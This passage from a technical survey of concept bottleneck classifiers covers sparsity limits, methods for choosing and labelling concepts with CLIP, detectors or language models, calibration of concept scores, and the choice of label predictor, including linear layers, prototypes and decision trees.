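C is the number of classes, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i. If each of 200 species has five non-zero weights, the NEC is 5, even if the species together use hundreds of concepts. To reach a target NEC, the method starts with a penalty so strong that almost all weights are zero, lowers it step by step until the NEC is close to the target, and then removes the smallest surplus weights.

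Showing only the five largest weights of an ordinary model is not equivalent to training a model with an NEC of 5. They deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species in three classifiers. This changed 0.12% of the predictions in their own classifier, which they had trained with an NEC of 5, 49% in that of Oikarinen and colleagues, and 81% in that of Yang and colleagues.

That classifier, VLG-CBM, starts from concepts that GPT-3 generates for each class. An object detector then searches each training image for the concepts of that image's class, and the builder discards any concept the detector never finds. The detector's bounding boxes provide the labels for training the concept predictor.

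| Accuracy at NEC = 5 | CUB, CLIP | ImageNet, CLIP | CUB, other network | ImageNet, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained random layer | 25.4% | 18.0% | 68.9% | 41.5% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 31.4% | 52.9% | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | 42.0% | 24.3% | – | – |
| Yan and colleagues | 3.6% | 3.8% | – | – |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 60.4% | 59.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

With CLIP, the limit works much as intended, and the random layer falls far behind the best concepts. But in the third column, the random layer beats Oikarinen and colleagues' classifier by 15 points. The network in that column had already learned to classify these birds, so its embedding probably separates the species so well that a few arbitrary sums are enough to tell them apart. The five scores for each species can also be chosen from 512 random ones. A low NEC therefore reduces the problem but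 doesn't eliminate it.

The comparison also puts Yan and colleagues' method at a disadvantage. All classes share one short list of concepts in their design, so an NEC of 5 left it with five concepts for 200 species.

De Santis and colleagues found a more serious flaw in VLG-CBM's result. Its detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes that GPT-3 linked to that concept. If a concept is linked to only one species, learning to detect it is almost the same as learning to detect the species. With random words in place of the concepts, VLG-CBM still came close to black-box accuracy on CUB using only one or two concepts per prediction. When they had the detector check every concept on every image, accuracy with about five concepts fell to 69.1%, and real concepts did only slightly better than random words. A fair comparison therefore needs both a small number of concepts and concept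 labels that don't depend on the class.

They also object that NEC restricts the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts, but a varied class may need many. For example, pineapples in a field look quite different from peeled pineapples. They therefore count the concepts used for each image, so different images can use different concepts.

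### Learning a short list

A classifier with a long list of attributes can be accurate even when the scores are meaningless, so one response is to search for a short list. Yan and colleagues train a small number of vectors in CLIP's embedding space to classify the images, with a penalty that keeps the vectors close to the embeddings of real attributes. They then replace each vector with the nearest attribute generated by GPT-3. With 32 attributes, their bird classifier was 60.3% accurate, about the same as Yang and colleagues' method with 200 (60.9%).

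Kolek and colleagues make the replacement during training, so that the vectors adapt to the written concepts. They do this for information pursuit, where one network chooses the next question and another predicts the label:

1. Start with K vectors, for example the embeddings of K questions from a language model.
2. Snap each vector to the nearest of about 300,000 written concepts, and let CLIP answer yes or no.
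3. Update the two networks four times while the questions stay fixed.
4. Update the vectors once while the networks stay fixed, then return to step 2.

Snapping makes a question change in jumps, so it gives training no direction for the update. Step 4 therefore calculates the update as if the vector had not been snapped. The alternation matters because the first network chooses questions by their position in the list. If question 17 changes from "wings" to "stripes", what the network learned about when to choose question 17 no longer applies. Updating everything at once lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.5% to 72.1% on CUB, but raised it slightly on CIFAR-100.

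On all six datasets, the learned questions gave higher accuracy than questions straight from a language model, but lower accuracy than the black-box model. The figures above are for 10 questions per image on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CUB. The advantage over earlier bottleneck models was small. On CIFAR-100, the learned set reached 68.0%, compared with 67.4% for Yang and colleagues, but it used 823 unrounded scores, and random words may also do well in that setting.

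Snapping ensures that each question is written in words, but the words may not make sense for the task. During training, for example, "wide mouth" turned into "freight maul". CLIP's answer to a question also depends on the other questions in the list, because the answer is "yes" when the question scores above the midpoint between the image's lowest and highest scores. In one example, an image of a jellyfish got a "yes" for "anemone".

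### Keeping a few concepts for each image

A low NEC still allows an image to involve thousands of concepts, because each class can use different ones. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, limit the number of concepts per image instead. They factorise a trained network's activations into a dictionary of recurring patterns, which serve as the concepts. For each image, they compute the similarity between its activations and every pattern, subtract a learned threshold, keep the k highest results and set the rest to zero. A linear model then predicts the label from the remaining values.

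| ImageNet | Accuracy | Concepts affecting any class, per image |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 80.9% | – |
| Schrodi and colleagues, all concepts | 79.8% | 3,000 |
| Schrodi and colleagues, k highest | 79.3% | 42 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 78.8% | 3,019 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 78.1% | 4,238 |

Cutting the number of concepts from 3,000 to 42 lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. On CUB, the classifier kept about a third of its concepts per image and reached 75.0% accuracy, slightly below VLG-CBM's 75.4%. Schrodi and colleagues also ran the random control. As they lowered k, accuracy fell quickly with random patterns but stayed high with the discovered ones.

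But the discovered concepts are sets of image crops, not written questions. GPT-4o described many of them well but did poorly on abstract ones, so the researchers had to correct or write those descriptions by hand.

### Adding what is missing

Looking through confused classes by hand is slow, and recent work automates it. For text, one earlier method repeatedly shows a language model misclassified examples and requests new concepts. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, use a black-box model to find the gaps, and take the new concepts from a sparse autoencoder:

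1. Predict the black-box model's outputs from the concepts chosen so far, using a weighted sum. The differences that remain form the residual, R.
2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the regions that influence the black-box model but not the current classifier.
3. List the autoencoder's features that are active in those regions.
4. Add the feature with the highest ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ holds the activations of feature j across all images. This is the feature that best matches the remaining errors.
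5. Retrain the classifier and repeat until it is close enough to the black-box model, or until new features stop helping.

On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped the classifier recognize chainsaws. The fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. Across six image datasets, the method chose 145 features on average and scored 0.4 percentage points below the black-box model, while random selection used 231 features and scored 2.1 points below. On news articles, 94 features gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier using 31,477 features.

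Skin lesions were harder, and the classifier needed 135 features to reach 90% of its final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. Stammer and colleagues attribute this partly to difficult, unbalanced classes and partly to a weak black-box model.

The method cannot add a concept that the autoencoder lacks. It also measures sufficiency against the black-box model, so if that model relies on a misleading shortcut, the method will select concepts that reproduce the shortcut. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the final list, which is feasible with a few dozen concepts but not with thousands.

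## Getting the questions answered

Once the builder has a list of questions, the classifier needs a way to answer them for every new input. The builder can train a network on human answers, look for each concept inside an existing network, train a network to imitate a vision-language model's scores, or ask the vision-language model each question directly. The last three methods need few or no human answers, but their answers are usually less accurate.

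### Training on human answers

Koh and colleagues resized one layer of an image network to have one output per concept, and trained each output to match the human answers. Their bird models had an error rate of about 3%, against 9% for probes. A low error rate was easier to reach because only about 20% of the 112 CUB attributes are present in a bird on average, so a model that always answered "no" would be wrong only 20% of the time. The human answers were also the same for every image of a species, so a model that recognises the species and gives its usual belly colour is marked correct even when the belly is out of view.

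Labelling each photograph separately would avoid this, but 4,800 training photographs and 112 concepts make about 540,000 answers.

Even a full set of human labels doesn't guarantee good answers. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues measured answers by precision (how often the answers a model gives are right), recall (how often it gives an answer when it should) and the F1 score, which is high only if both are high. A bottleneck model trained on 25,000 labelled photographs of celebrities averaged an F1 of 0.77 across its concepts, compared with 0.99 on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. Some of the face concepts, such as "big lips", are matters of judgement.

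### Finding a direction in a trained network

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model needs far fewer human answers because it reuses a finished network. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, took 50 pairs of images for each concept, one image with the concept and one without, and recorded the network's embedding of each image. A linear classifier then found the boundary that best separated the two groups. The vector **c** at right angles to this boundary is the concept's direction, and an image's concept score is its position along it:

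score = ⟨f(x), **c**⟩ / ‖**c**‖²

Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the direction for "striped" is (1, 2). An image with embedding (3, 1) scores (3 + 2)/5 = 1, and one with embedding (1, −1) scores (1 − 2)/5 = −0.2. The formula leaves out the offset of the boundary, so a score of zero does not mark the point where "no" becomes "yes".

Using eight concepts, the converted network separated malignant from benign skin lesions almost as well as the original, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.947 against 0.963. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 everyday classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that their 170 concepts could not separate such fine classes. Adding a second predictor that uses the embedding directly raised accuracy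 to 68.0%, but that part of the prediction bypasses the concepts. A replication, *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, confirmed most of their findings but could not fully confirm that conversion preserves performance.

These figures measure label accuracy, and a model can get the label right even when its answers about the concepts are wrong. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on synthetic pictures of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture. When they learned the concept directions from abstract patterns instead of the object pictures, the answers were 98% accurate on the patterns but only 77% accurate on the objects. The classifier still labelled every object correctly. When they replaced its label predictor with the correct rule from concepts to classes,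 label accuracy fell to 21%, because the original predictor had learned to compensate for the wrong answers.

The same experiments suggest a warning sign for loss of concept accuracy that requires no concept labels for the task. A builder can train a small classifier to tell the embeddings of the two image collections apart and compute 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. The result is 0 if the collections are indistinguishable and 2 if the classifier separates them perfectly. This value had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss in concept accuracy.

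### Training a network to match CLIP

CLIP can supply a direction without any example images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced **c** with CLIP's embedding of a word such as "stripes" and drew a longer list of concepts from ConceptNet. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0% to 60.0%. They caution that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as the "blue whitish veils" of some melanomas. The method works only if the classifier is built on CLIP's image encoder.

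Label-free concept bottleneck models remove that restriction. Oikarinen and colleagues build one in four steps:

1. Generate a list of concepts with a language model and filter it.
2. For every training image xᵢ and concept tⱼ, compute CLIP's similarity Pᵢⱼ = E_I(xᵢ) · E_T(tⱼ), where E_I and E_T are its image and text encoders. Record the features that the existing network computes for the same images.
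3. Train a linear layer that turns those features into concept scores, so that each concept's scores rise and fall with CLIP's across the training images. Drop any concept whose match on held-out images is below 0.45.
4. Train a label predictor with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

To measure the match in step 3, they standardise a concept's scores **q** and CLIP's similarities **p** to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every entry, and take the cosine between the two lists:

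sim = (**q**³ · **p**³) / (‖**q**³‖ ‖**p**³‖)

Cubing emphasizes images that match the concept strongly. An image two standard deviations above the mean gets a value of 8, and an image half a standard deviation above it gets 0.125, so the first counts 64 times as much as the second, rather than four times as much without cubing.

On ImageNet, the resulting classifier was 71.95% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the original network and 74.35% for the same network with a similarly sparse final layer. Training took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the dataset. No human answered any of the concept questions, and the 0.45 cut-off tests agreement with CLIP, which may be wrong.

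### Why a similarity is not a yes or no

CLIP was trained to bring the embeddings of images and their captions close together, so its similarity score measures how well a text matches an image. A photograph of a bird with a yellow head may score fairly high for "yellow belly" even if the belly isn't yellow. The scale is also arbitrary, and typical scores can differ between texts.

Suppose that CLIP compares six photographs with "yellow belly" and a birdwatcher answers the same question:

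| Photograph | Similarity | Birdwatcher | Cut-off 0.225 | Cut-off 0.25 | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | no | no | no | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.22 | no | no | no | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.23 | yes | yes | no | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.24 | no | yes | no | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.26 | yes | yes | yes | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.27 | yes | yes | yes | 0.97 |

The lower cut-off detects all three yellow bellies but also wrongly detects one in photograph 4. The higher cut-off avoids that error but misses the yellow belly in photograph 3. The explanations for photographs 3 and 4 depend on which cut-off the builder chose.

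Calibration converts the similarities into probabilities by fitting a curve to human answers, here 1/(1 + e^(−(100s − 23.5))) for a similarity s. About nine in ten photographs with a calibrated score near 0.9 should show a yellow belly. Calibration keeps the scores in the same order, so photograph 4 still wrongly scores above photograph 3. A label predictor can work without calibration because it can adjust its weights to any scale. But a person who reads "yellow belly: 0.26" will probably think the belly isn't yellow, even though the calibrated probability is 0.92.

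The label-free method has a similar problem. Its matching step does not depend on the mean of CLIP's scores, so it determines which images score higher than others but not what score counts as a "yes". If nearly every image in a dataset shows wings, an average score for "wings" still means that wings are present.

### Asking a model each question

A conversational vision-language model answers yes or no directly. The builder shows it an image and asks, for example, whether the belly is yellow. The computation required grows with the number of images times the number of questions, so builders often ask only about the training images and then train a smaller network to predict the model's answers.

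*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' answers with human labels. The figures give each possible answer equal weight, so "yes" counts as much as "no" even when it is rarer.

| Precision / recall | Birds (CUB) | Celebrity faces | Coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 53% / 58% | 58% / 65% | 32% / 30% |
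| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 97% / 90% | 56% / 54% | 18% / 64% |
| LLaVA-Phi3, asked outright | 92% / 66% | 69% / 67% | 13% / 13% |

No model was best on every dataset. All three did worst on the coloured shapes, even though their concepts are the simplest, probably because computer-generated scenes look unlike the photographs the models had learned from. The detector's figures for birds may be inflated if it searched each image only for concepts linked to that image's class, as in the original VLG-CBM.

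LLaVA-Phi3 is small, and Debole and colleagues expected larger models to answer better but cost more. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the frontier multimodal models of 2026, which it did not include.

How much wrong answers matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped 25% of the correct concept labels at random and trained a label-free model on the result. It still answered 98% of the questions correctly. With labels from CLIP, it answered only 56% correctly, although it classified 99% of the objects correctly. For the linear concept predictors they study, wrong labels do no harm if

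E[(c̃(x) − c*(x)) f(x)] = 0

where c̃ is the machine's answer, c* the true one and f(x) the network's features. Random mistakes are unrelated to the features and average out. If a model reports a boat whenever it sees water, the mistakes go with the features for water, and the concept predictor learns to call water a boat.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly in these pictures but often failed to detect other concepts. The concept predictor trained on its labels was 85% accurate, the best of the machine-labelled models. Yet even with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, it classified only 4% of the objects correctly, compared with 3% for guessing among the 36 classes. Each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so most answers are "no", and a predictor that misses concepts can still get most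 answers right.

One response is to record how reliable each machine answer is. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) provide error guarantees for labels from a language model, without assuming a particular data distribution, and account for the labels' uncertainty in training.

### Adding a few hundred human answers

A small number of human labels can correct much of the error. The method in *Concepts Worth Having* uses CLIP's image embeddings but ignores its answers. For each concept, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the answer for a new image from the labelled images near it. The influence of a labelled image with embedding z′ on a new one with embedding z depends on

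K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

which is largest when the two embeddings coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The constants α and ρ, which the method learns, set the overall size and how quickly the influence fades. If no labelled image is nearby, the model reports high uncertainty, and the builder can request human answers where they would help most.

The table gives the average AUC for the concepts on four datasets. All the methods used the same human-written list of concepts.

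| Source of the answers | Birds | Faces | Shapes | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, all training images | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Human labels, 340 images | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| CLIP similarity, used directly | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Network trained to match CLIP | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Network trained on detector labels | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
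| CLIP embeddings and 340 labelled images | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

On skin lesions, the methods without human answers did little better than chance at answering the concept questions. On birds, the network trained to match CLIP did slightly worse than chance, but it identified the species about as well as the model trained on all the human labels, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.69.

The hybrid's scores were also much better calibrated. Debole and colleagues used a measure that accumulates the gaps between predicted probabilities and actual answers, where 0 is perfect. The hybrid got 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the models trained on all the human labels and 0.77 to 0.89 for raw CLIP similarity. So even an accurate concept predictor may need calibrating before anyone reads its scores as probabilities.

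### Questions about text

Answering questions about text involves the same choice between similarity scores that are quick to compute and direct answers. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that asking a language model all 476 of their questions about 560,000 encyclopedia entries would take over 266 million calls. They instead use a sentence-embedding model, which represents texts as vectors, to measure the similarity between each text and each concept. This took about 1.6 hours for the largest datasets, while a language model took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts per dataset.

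They then correct the scores before training the concept predictor. ChatGPT wrote a separate list of concepts for each class, and the correction sets a concept's score to zero if the concept was written for a different class than the text's. It also removes negative scores.

| Accuracy | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities, uncorrected | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
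| Similarities, corrected | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Language-model answers for 1,000 texts | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Black-box model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

The correction makes the classifier as accurate as the black-box model, but it uses the true label. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, the correction sets it to zero for a positive review, even one that complains about the price. The concept predictor then learns partly whether a review is negative, which improves accuracy but makes its answer for "overpriced" a less reliable sign that the review complains about the price.

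Crowdworkers rated how well each concept described the texts that scored highest for it. The corrected model averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the model trained on language-model answers, although the two tied on film reviews. Because these ratings cover only the highest-scoring texts, they can reveal where a model wrongly detected a concept but not where it missed one.

Asking every question is practical when the dataset is small or the answers are valuable. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) did this to predict brain activity in three people listening to stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence describes a physical action, and two smaller language models answered them for each stretch of ten words. A weighted sum of the answers predicted the response of each small region of the brain.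 On average, the predictions correlated with the measured responses 26% more strongly than those from an established set of 985 readable word features. In one listener, just 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for the word features.

To reduce computation, Benara and colleagues trained one small network to give all 674 answers at once. It agreed with the language model on 88.5% of them, and the average correlation hardly changed (0.113 compared with 0.114). Each prediction draws on many questions and several stretches of text, so individual mistakes tend to average out. Mistakes would matter more in an explanation of one decision, where a person reads each answer.

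Concept scores can also form the basis of a reward model, which rates a language model's replies so that training can favour the better ones. The reward model rates each reply on several named qualities and combines those ratings into the reward. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites one such design, *Interpretable reward modeling with active concept bottlenecks*. Wrong ratings are a particular risk here, because training favours any reply that gets a high reward, even by mistake.

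### Images and text together

Some inputs combine an image with text, such as a news photograph and the summary of its article. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of answers for each pair. Claude 4.5 Sonnet generated 195 concepts for sorting news into sport, music, food and technology. CLIP scored each concept against the photograph, a sentence-embedding model scored it against the summary, and the sum of the two scores was the training label. The classifier joins CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text into one vector and predicts the concept scores from it.

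Its label predictor learns a curve for each concept instead of a fixed weight, so a concept's contribution can level off once its score is high. In a separate comparison, this roughly halved the typical error in the concept scores, from 0.220 to 0.107. The full method also penalises scores that carry extra information about the label. It was 97.7% accurate on the news, compared with 98.5% for the black-box model. On 15 bird species, with descriptions generated from the attribute labels, it was 79.3% accurate, compared with 91.3% for the black-box model.

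The model's typical error in concept scores on the news data was 0.079, compared with 1.806 for a label-free model. Much of that gap may be a matter of scale, because the label-free model's matching step ignores the size of the scores, while the error depends on it. The reference scores also came from machines, so a low error shows that the model imitated them well, but the model and the reference scores could both be wrong about what the photograph shows. Adding the two similarities also hides whether the evidence for a concept was in the picture or in the text.

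### Checking the answers by hand

With any of these methods, the builder can find the bad answers by labelling a small sample:

1. Draw about 200 random inputs from the setting where people will use the classifier. Inputs from the collection that taught the concepts can make the answers look far better than they are.
2. Have two people answer every question separately, without seeing the class or the model's answer, and let them choose "cannot tell". Rewrite or drop questions on which they often disagree.
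3. Add examples of rare concepts. If a concept occurs in 5% of inputs, 200 of them contain about ten cases. Finding eight of the ten gives a recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. Take the extra examples from classes where the concept is common. Choosing inputs that the model scores highly would leave out the ones it misses.
4. Use half of the sample to set a cut-off or fit a calibration curve for each concept, and keep the other half for measuring accuracy.
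5. Report the number of positive cases, the precision, the recall and the AUC for every concept. Calculate precision from the random inputs only, since the added cases would inflate it. An average accuracy of 95% over ten concepts could mean that nine are perfect and one is no better than a coin toss.
6. Start repairs with inaccurate concepts that have large weights, because they do the most damage to the explanations. Collect more human answers for them or remove them, then retrain the label predictor.

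## Learning to predict from the answers

Once a classifier can answer its questions, it needs a rule that turns the answers into a label. The builder must choose what kind of rule to use, and whether to train it on correct answers or on the concept predictor's own answers, which contain mistakes.

### Three ways to train

Each training example consists of an input x, the correct answers c and the label y. Koh and colleagues use two loss functions, which are numbers that grow as predictions get worse. L_C measures the error in the answers, summed over the concepts, and L_Y measures the error in the label. They compare three ways of training the concept predictor g and the label predictor f:

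| Scheme | What g minimises | What f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, the label predictor learns from correct answers but later uses predicted ones. Suppose a concept predictor rarely scores a black throat above 0.6, even when the throat is plainly black. A label predictor trained only on zeros and ones will treat 0.6 as weak evidence. In sequential training, it trains on predicted scores such as 0.6 and can learn to give them more weight. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, describe sequential training as a compromise, because it avoids this mismatch without letting the label influence the concept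 scores. Sequential training also needs correct answers only to train the concept predictor, so the label predictor can learn from images without concept annotations.

Joint training lets the label influence the concept scores, and λ, the weight on the concept loss, sets how much. Suppose one model has a label loss of 0.20 and a concept loss of 0.10, and another has a label loss of 0.15 and a concept loss of 0.40. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.30 and 0.55, so training prefers the first model. With λ = 0.01, they are 0.201 and 0.154, so it prefers the second, whose answers about the concepts are much worse. As λ approaches zero, the concept loss drops out of the total and the result is a black-box model. As λ goes to infinity, the label loss no longer affects the concept predictor, so joint training becomes sequential training.

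Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds because these values gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. Joint training risks leakage, where the scores come to carry information about the label beyond what the concept names describe. Knab and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers and found no dominant scheme.

### The first comparison with black-box models

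Koh and colleagues trained all three kinds of bottleneck, as well as black-box models with the same underlying networks. The knee figures are root mean square errors on a grade that runs from 0 to 3, and the bird figures are the share of photographs assigned the wrong species. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Knees (OAI) | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 |
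| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Black box | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Black box without a narrow layer | 0.443 | 0.173 |
| Black box that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 0.162 |

On the knee data, the sequential and joint bottlenecks were slightly more accurate than the black box. The independent bottleneck's accuracy varied too much between training runs to show a clear difference from the black box. On the bird data, all three bottlenecks were less accurate than the black box, but the joint one was only about a third as far behind as the sequential one.

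The last two rows help explain the result. The main black-box model had a layer with as many units as there were concepts, and removing that layer made almost no difference. The narrow layer is therefore harmless in itself, and the disadvantage on birds comes from making it represent the concepts. The model in the last row learned to predict the concepts as an extra task but did not have to base the label on them. It is the fairer comparison because it had the same concept labels as the bottlenecks. Against this model, the joint bottleneck's disadvantage on birds grows from 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points.

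CUB's class-level labels also limit what the independent scheme can learn. The label predictor trains on at most 200 different sets of answers, none of which contains a mistake.

### When a bottleneck needs less data

With about a quarter of the knee data (roughly 5,300 training examples), the sequential bottleneck performed about as well as the black box did with all 21,340, but each example needs ten extra gradings. Koh and colleagues suggest that the extra grading can be worthwhile in medicine, where a new example may require an invasive procedure and a doctor is already looking at the existing ones. On birds, the independent and sequential bottlenecks were less accurate than the black box at every training set size. The joint bottleneck was slightly better than the black box when data were scarce.

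To understand when concepts help, Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which every relation is linear. The input has d numbers and there are k concepts. Each concept is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance σ_C², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². The excess error is the squared error beyond that of the best possible predictor. With a large number n of training examples, it is roughly

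black box: d(σ_C² + σ_Y²) / n

independent bottleneck: at most (dσ_C² + kσ_Y²) / n

The black box has to estimate d weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise. In the bottleneck, the label noise affects only the k weights of the last step. Dividing the second expression by the first gives

ratio ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 1,000 input numbers, ten concepts, a label noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. Swapping the two noise levels raises the bound to 0.91, and the concepts may hardly help. A bottleneck is most useful when the concepts are few and less noisy than the label.

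The analysis assumes that the question set is sufficient. It is unclear whether the knee data meet the noise condition. Two radiologists read each grade, and a third settled some of their disagreements, but eight of the ten findings came from a single reader.

### Logits, probabilities or yes and no

A concept predictor first computes a logit, a number that can take any value, and the logistic function turns it into a probability. The label predictor can receive the logit, the probability, or a yes-or-no answer.

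| Concept predictor's verdict | Logit | Probability | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident no | −4 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.50 | depends on the cut-off |
| Probably yes | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Confident yes | 4 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Even more confident yes | 8 | 0.9997 | 1 |

The joint bird model had an error of 0.199 with logits and 0.224 with probabilities. Koh and colleagues suspect that restricting the scores to between 0 and 1 makes training harder. Another possible reason is that the label predictor can use differences between logits that almost disappear in the probabilities. In the last two rows, the probabilities are almost the same but one logit is twice the other, even though both mean that the concept is present.

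Whether the answers are expressed as probabilities or logits also determines what an absent concept contributes to a weighted sum. With probabilities, a confident "no" contributes almost nothing. Knab and colleagues point out that a score of zero can stand for weak evidence, evidence against the concept, or a question that the image can't settle. Logits separate the last two, because a confident "no" is negative and an undecided answer is zero. But no particular logit means "yes", which makes it harder for a person to correct an answer.

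Yes-or-no answers are the easiest to read and, according to Knab and colleagues, the least prone to leakage. But rounding scores to yes or no discards the difference between 0.51 and 0.99, and it made Kolek and colleagues' bird classifier less accurate. Most published models use continuous scores.

### Weighted sums

Linear layers, which compute a weighted sum for each class, are by far the most common label predictors in Knab and colleagues' survey. A dense layer for the bird data has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights. A reader can check any of them, but a full explanation of one species' score has 112 terms, compared with a handful for a sparse layer.

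Zhang and colleagues simplify the weights instead. Their classifier learns a prototype for each class, a list of which concepts should be present (1) and absent (0), and picks the class with the smallest distance

d = Σ |concept score − prototype value|

The photograph in the invented example at the start scored 0.9 for a yellow belly, 0.1 for a hooked bill and 0.8 for a black throat. Its distance is 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.8 from a species with the prototype (1, 1, 0) and 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4 from one with (1, 0, 1), so the classifier picks the second. The builder can also measure how far images usually lie from the prototype of their true species and have the classifier list every species within, say, the distance that covers 95% of images. The list then contains several species for an ambiguous photograph and is empty for one that resembles no prototype.

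For scores between 0 and 1, the distance to a prototype is a weighted sum in which every concept counts equally for or against the class. Prototypes are therefore linear classifiers too, although Zhang and colleagues present them as an alternative to linear classifiers, which they consider too limited. Prototypes are easier to read than a dense layer, but a dense layer can express everything they can.

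Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that a linear step is often too simple, and their objection applies when the meaning of one concept depends on another. Suppose males of species A have a red cap and no streaks, females have streaks and no red cap, and birds of species B have both or neither. A linear classifier computes the score b + w₁ × (red cap) + w₂ × (streaks) and predicts species A if the score is positive. The two kinds of A require b + w₁ > 0 and b + w₂ > 0, which add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0. The two kinds of B require b < 0 and b + w₁ + w₂ < 0, which add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂ < 0, so no choice of b, w₁ and w₂ classifies all four kinds correctly.

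The objection is right in principle, but such cases seem to matter little on the usual benchmarks. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* compares linear and multilayer label predictors on nine datasets, using each dataset's full list of concepts, and their accuracies never differ by more than 1.3 percentage points. Koh and colleagues also found similar accuracy on knee X-rays when they replaced their three-layer network with a linear layer, although corrections by a person then helped less. CUB can hardly test the objection, because with class-level labels the prototype rule, which is linear, identifies every species perfectly from correct answers as long as each species has a unique set of answers.

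### Networks, trees and rules

A multilayer network can represent any combination of concepts, but it makes the step from concepts to label opaque, as in the knee model. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) compared label predictors by their error and by the number of symbols needed to write them down. Multilayer networks were rarely the best choice, because simpler formulas were often as accurate.

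A decision tree can handle combinations of answers and remain readable. Each step depends on the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the path to the final prediction is the explanation. *ConceptTree* (2026) compares a tree with a sparse linear model on the same concepts for robot tasks. The tree's paths averaged about three or four conditions, while the linear model spread its evidence over many concepts.

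Every split in a tree divides the training data, so later splits are based on fewer examples and chance can easily affect them. A tree with eight levels has 256 endpoints, which leaves an average of about 19 of the 4,800 bird photographs at each. Chattopadhyay and colleagues criticise classical trees for this weakness.

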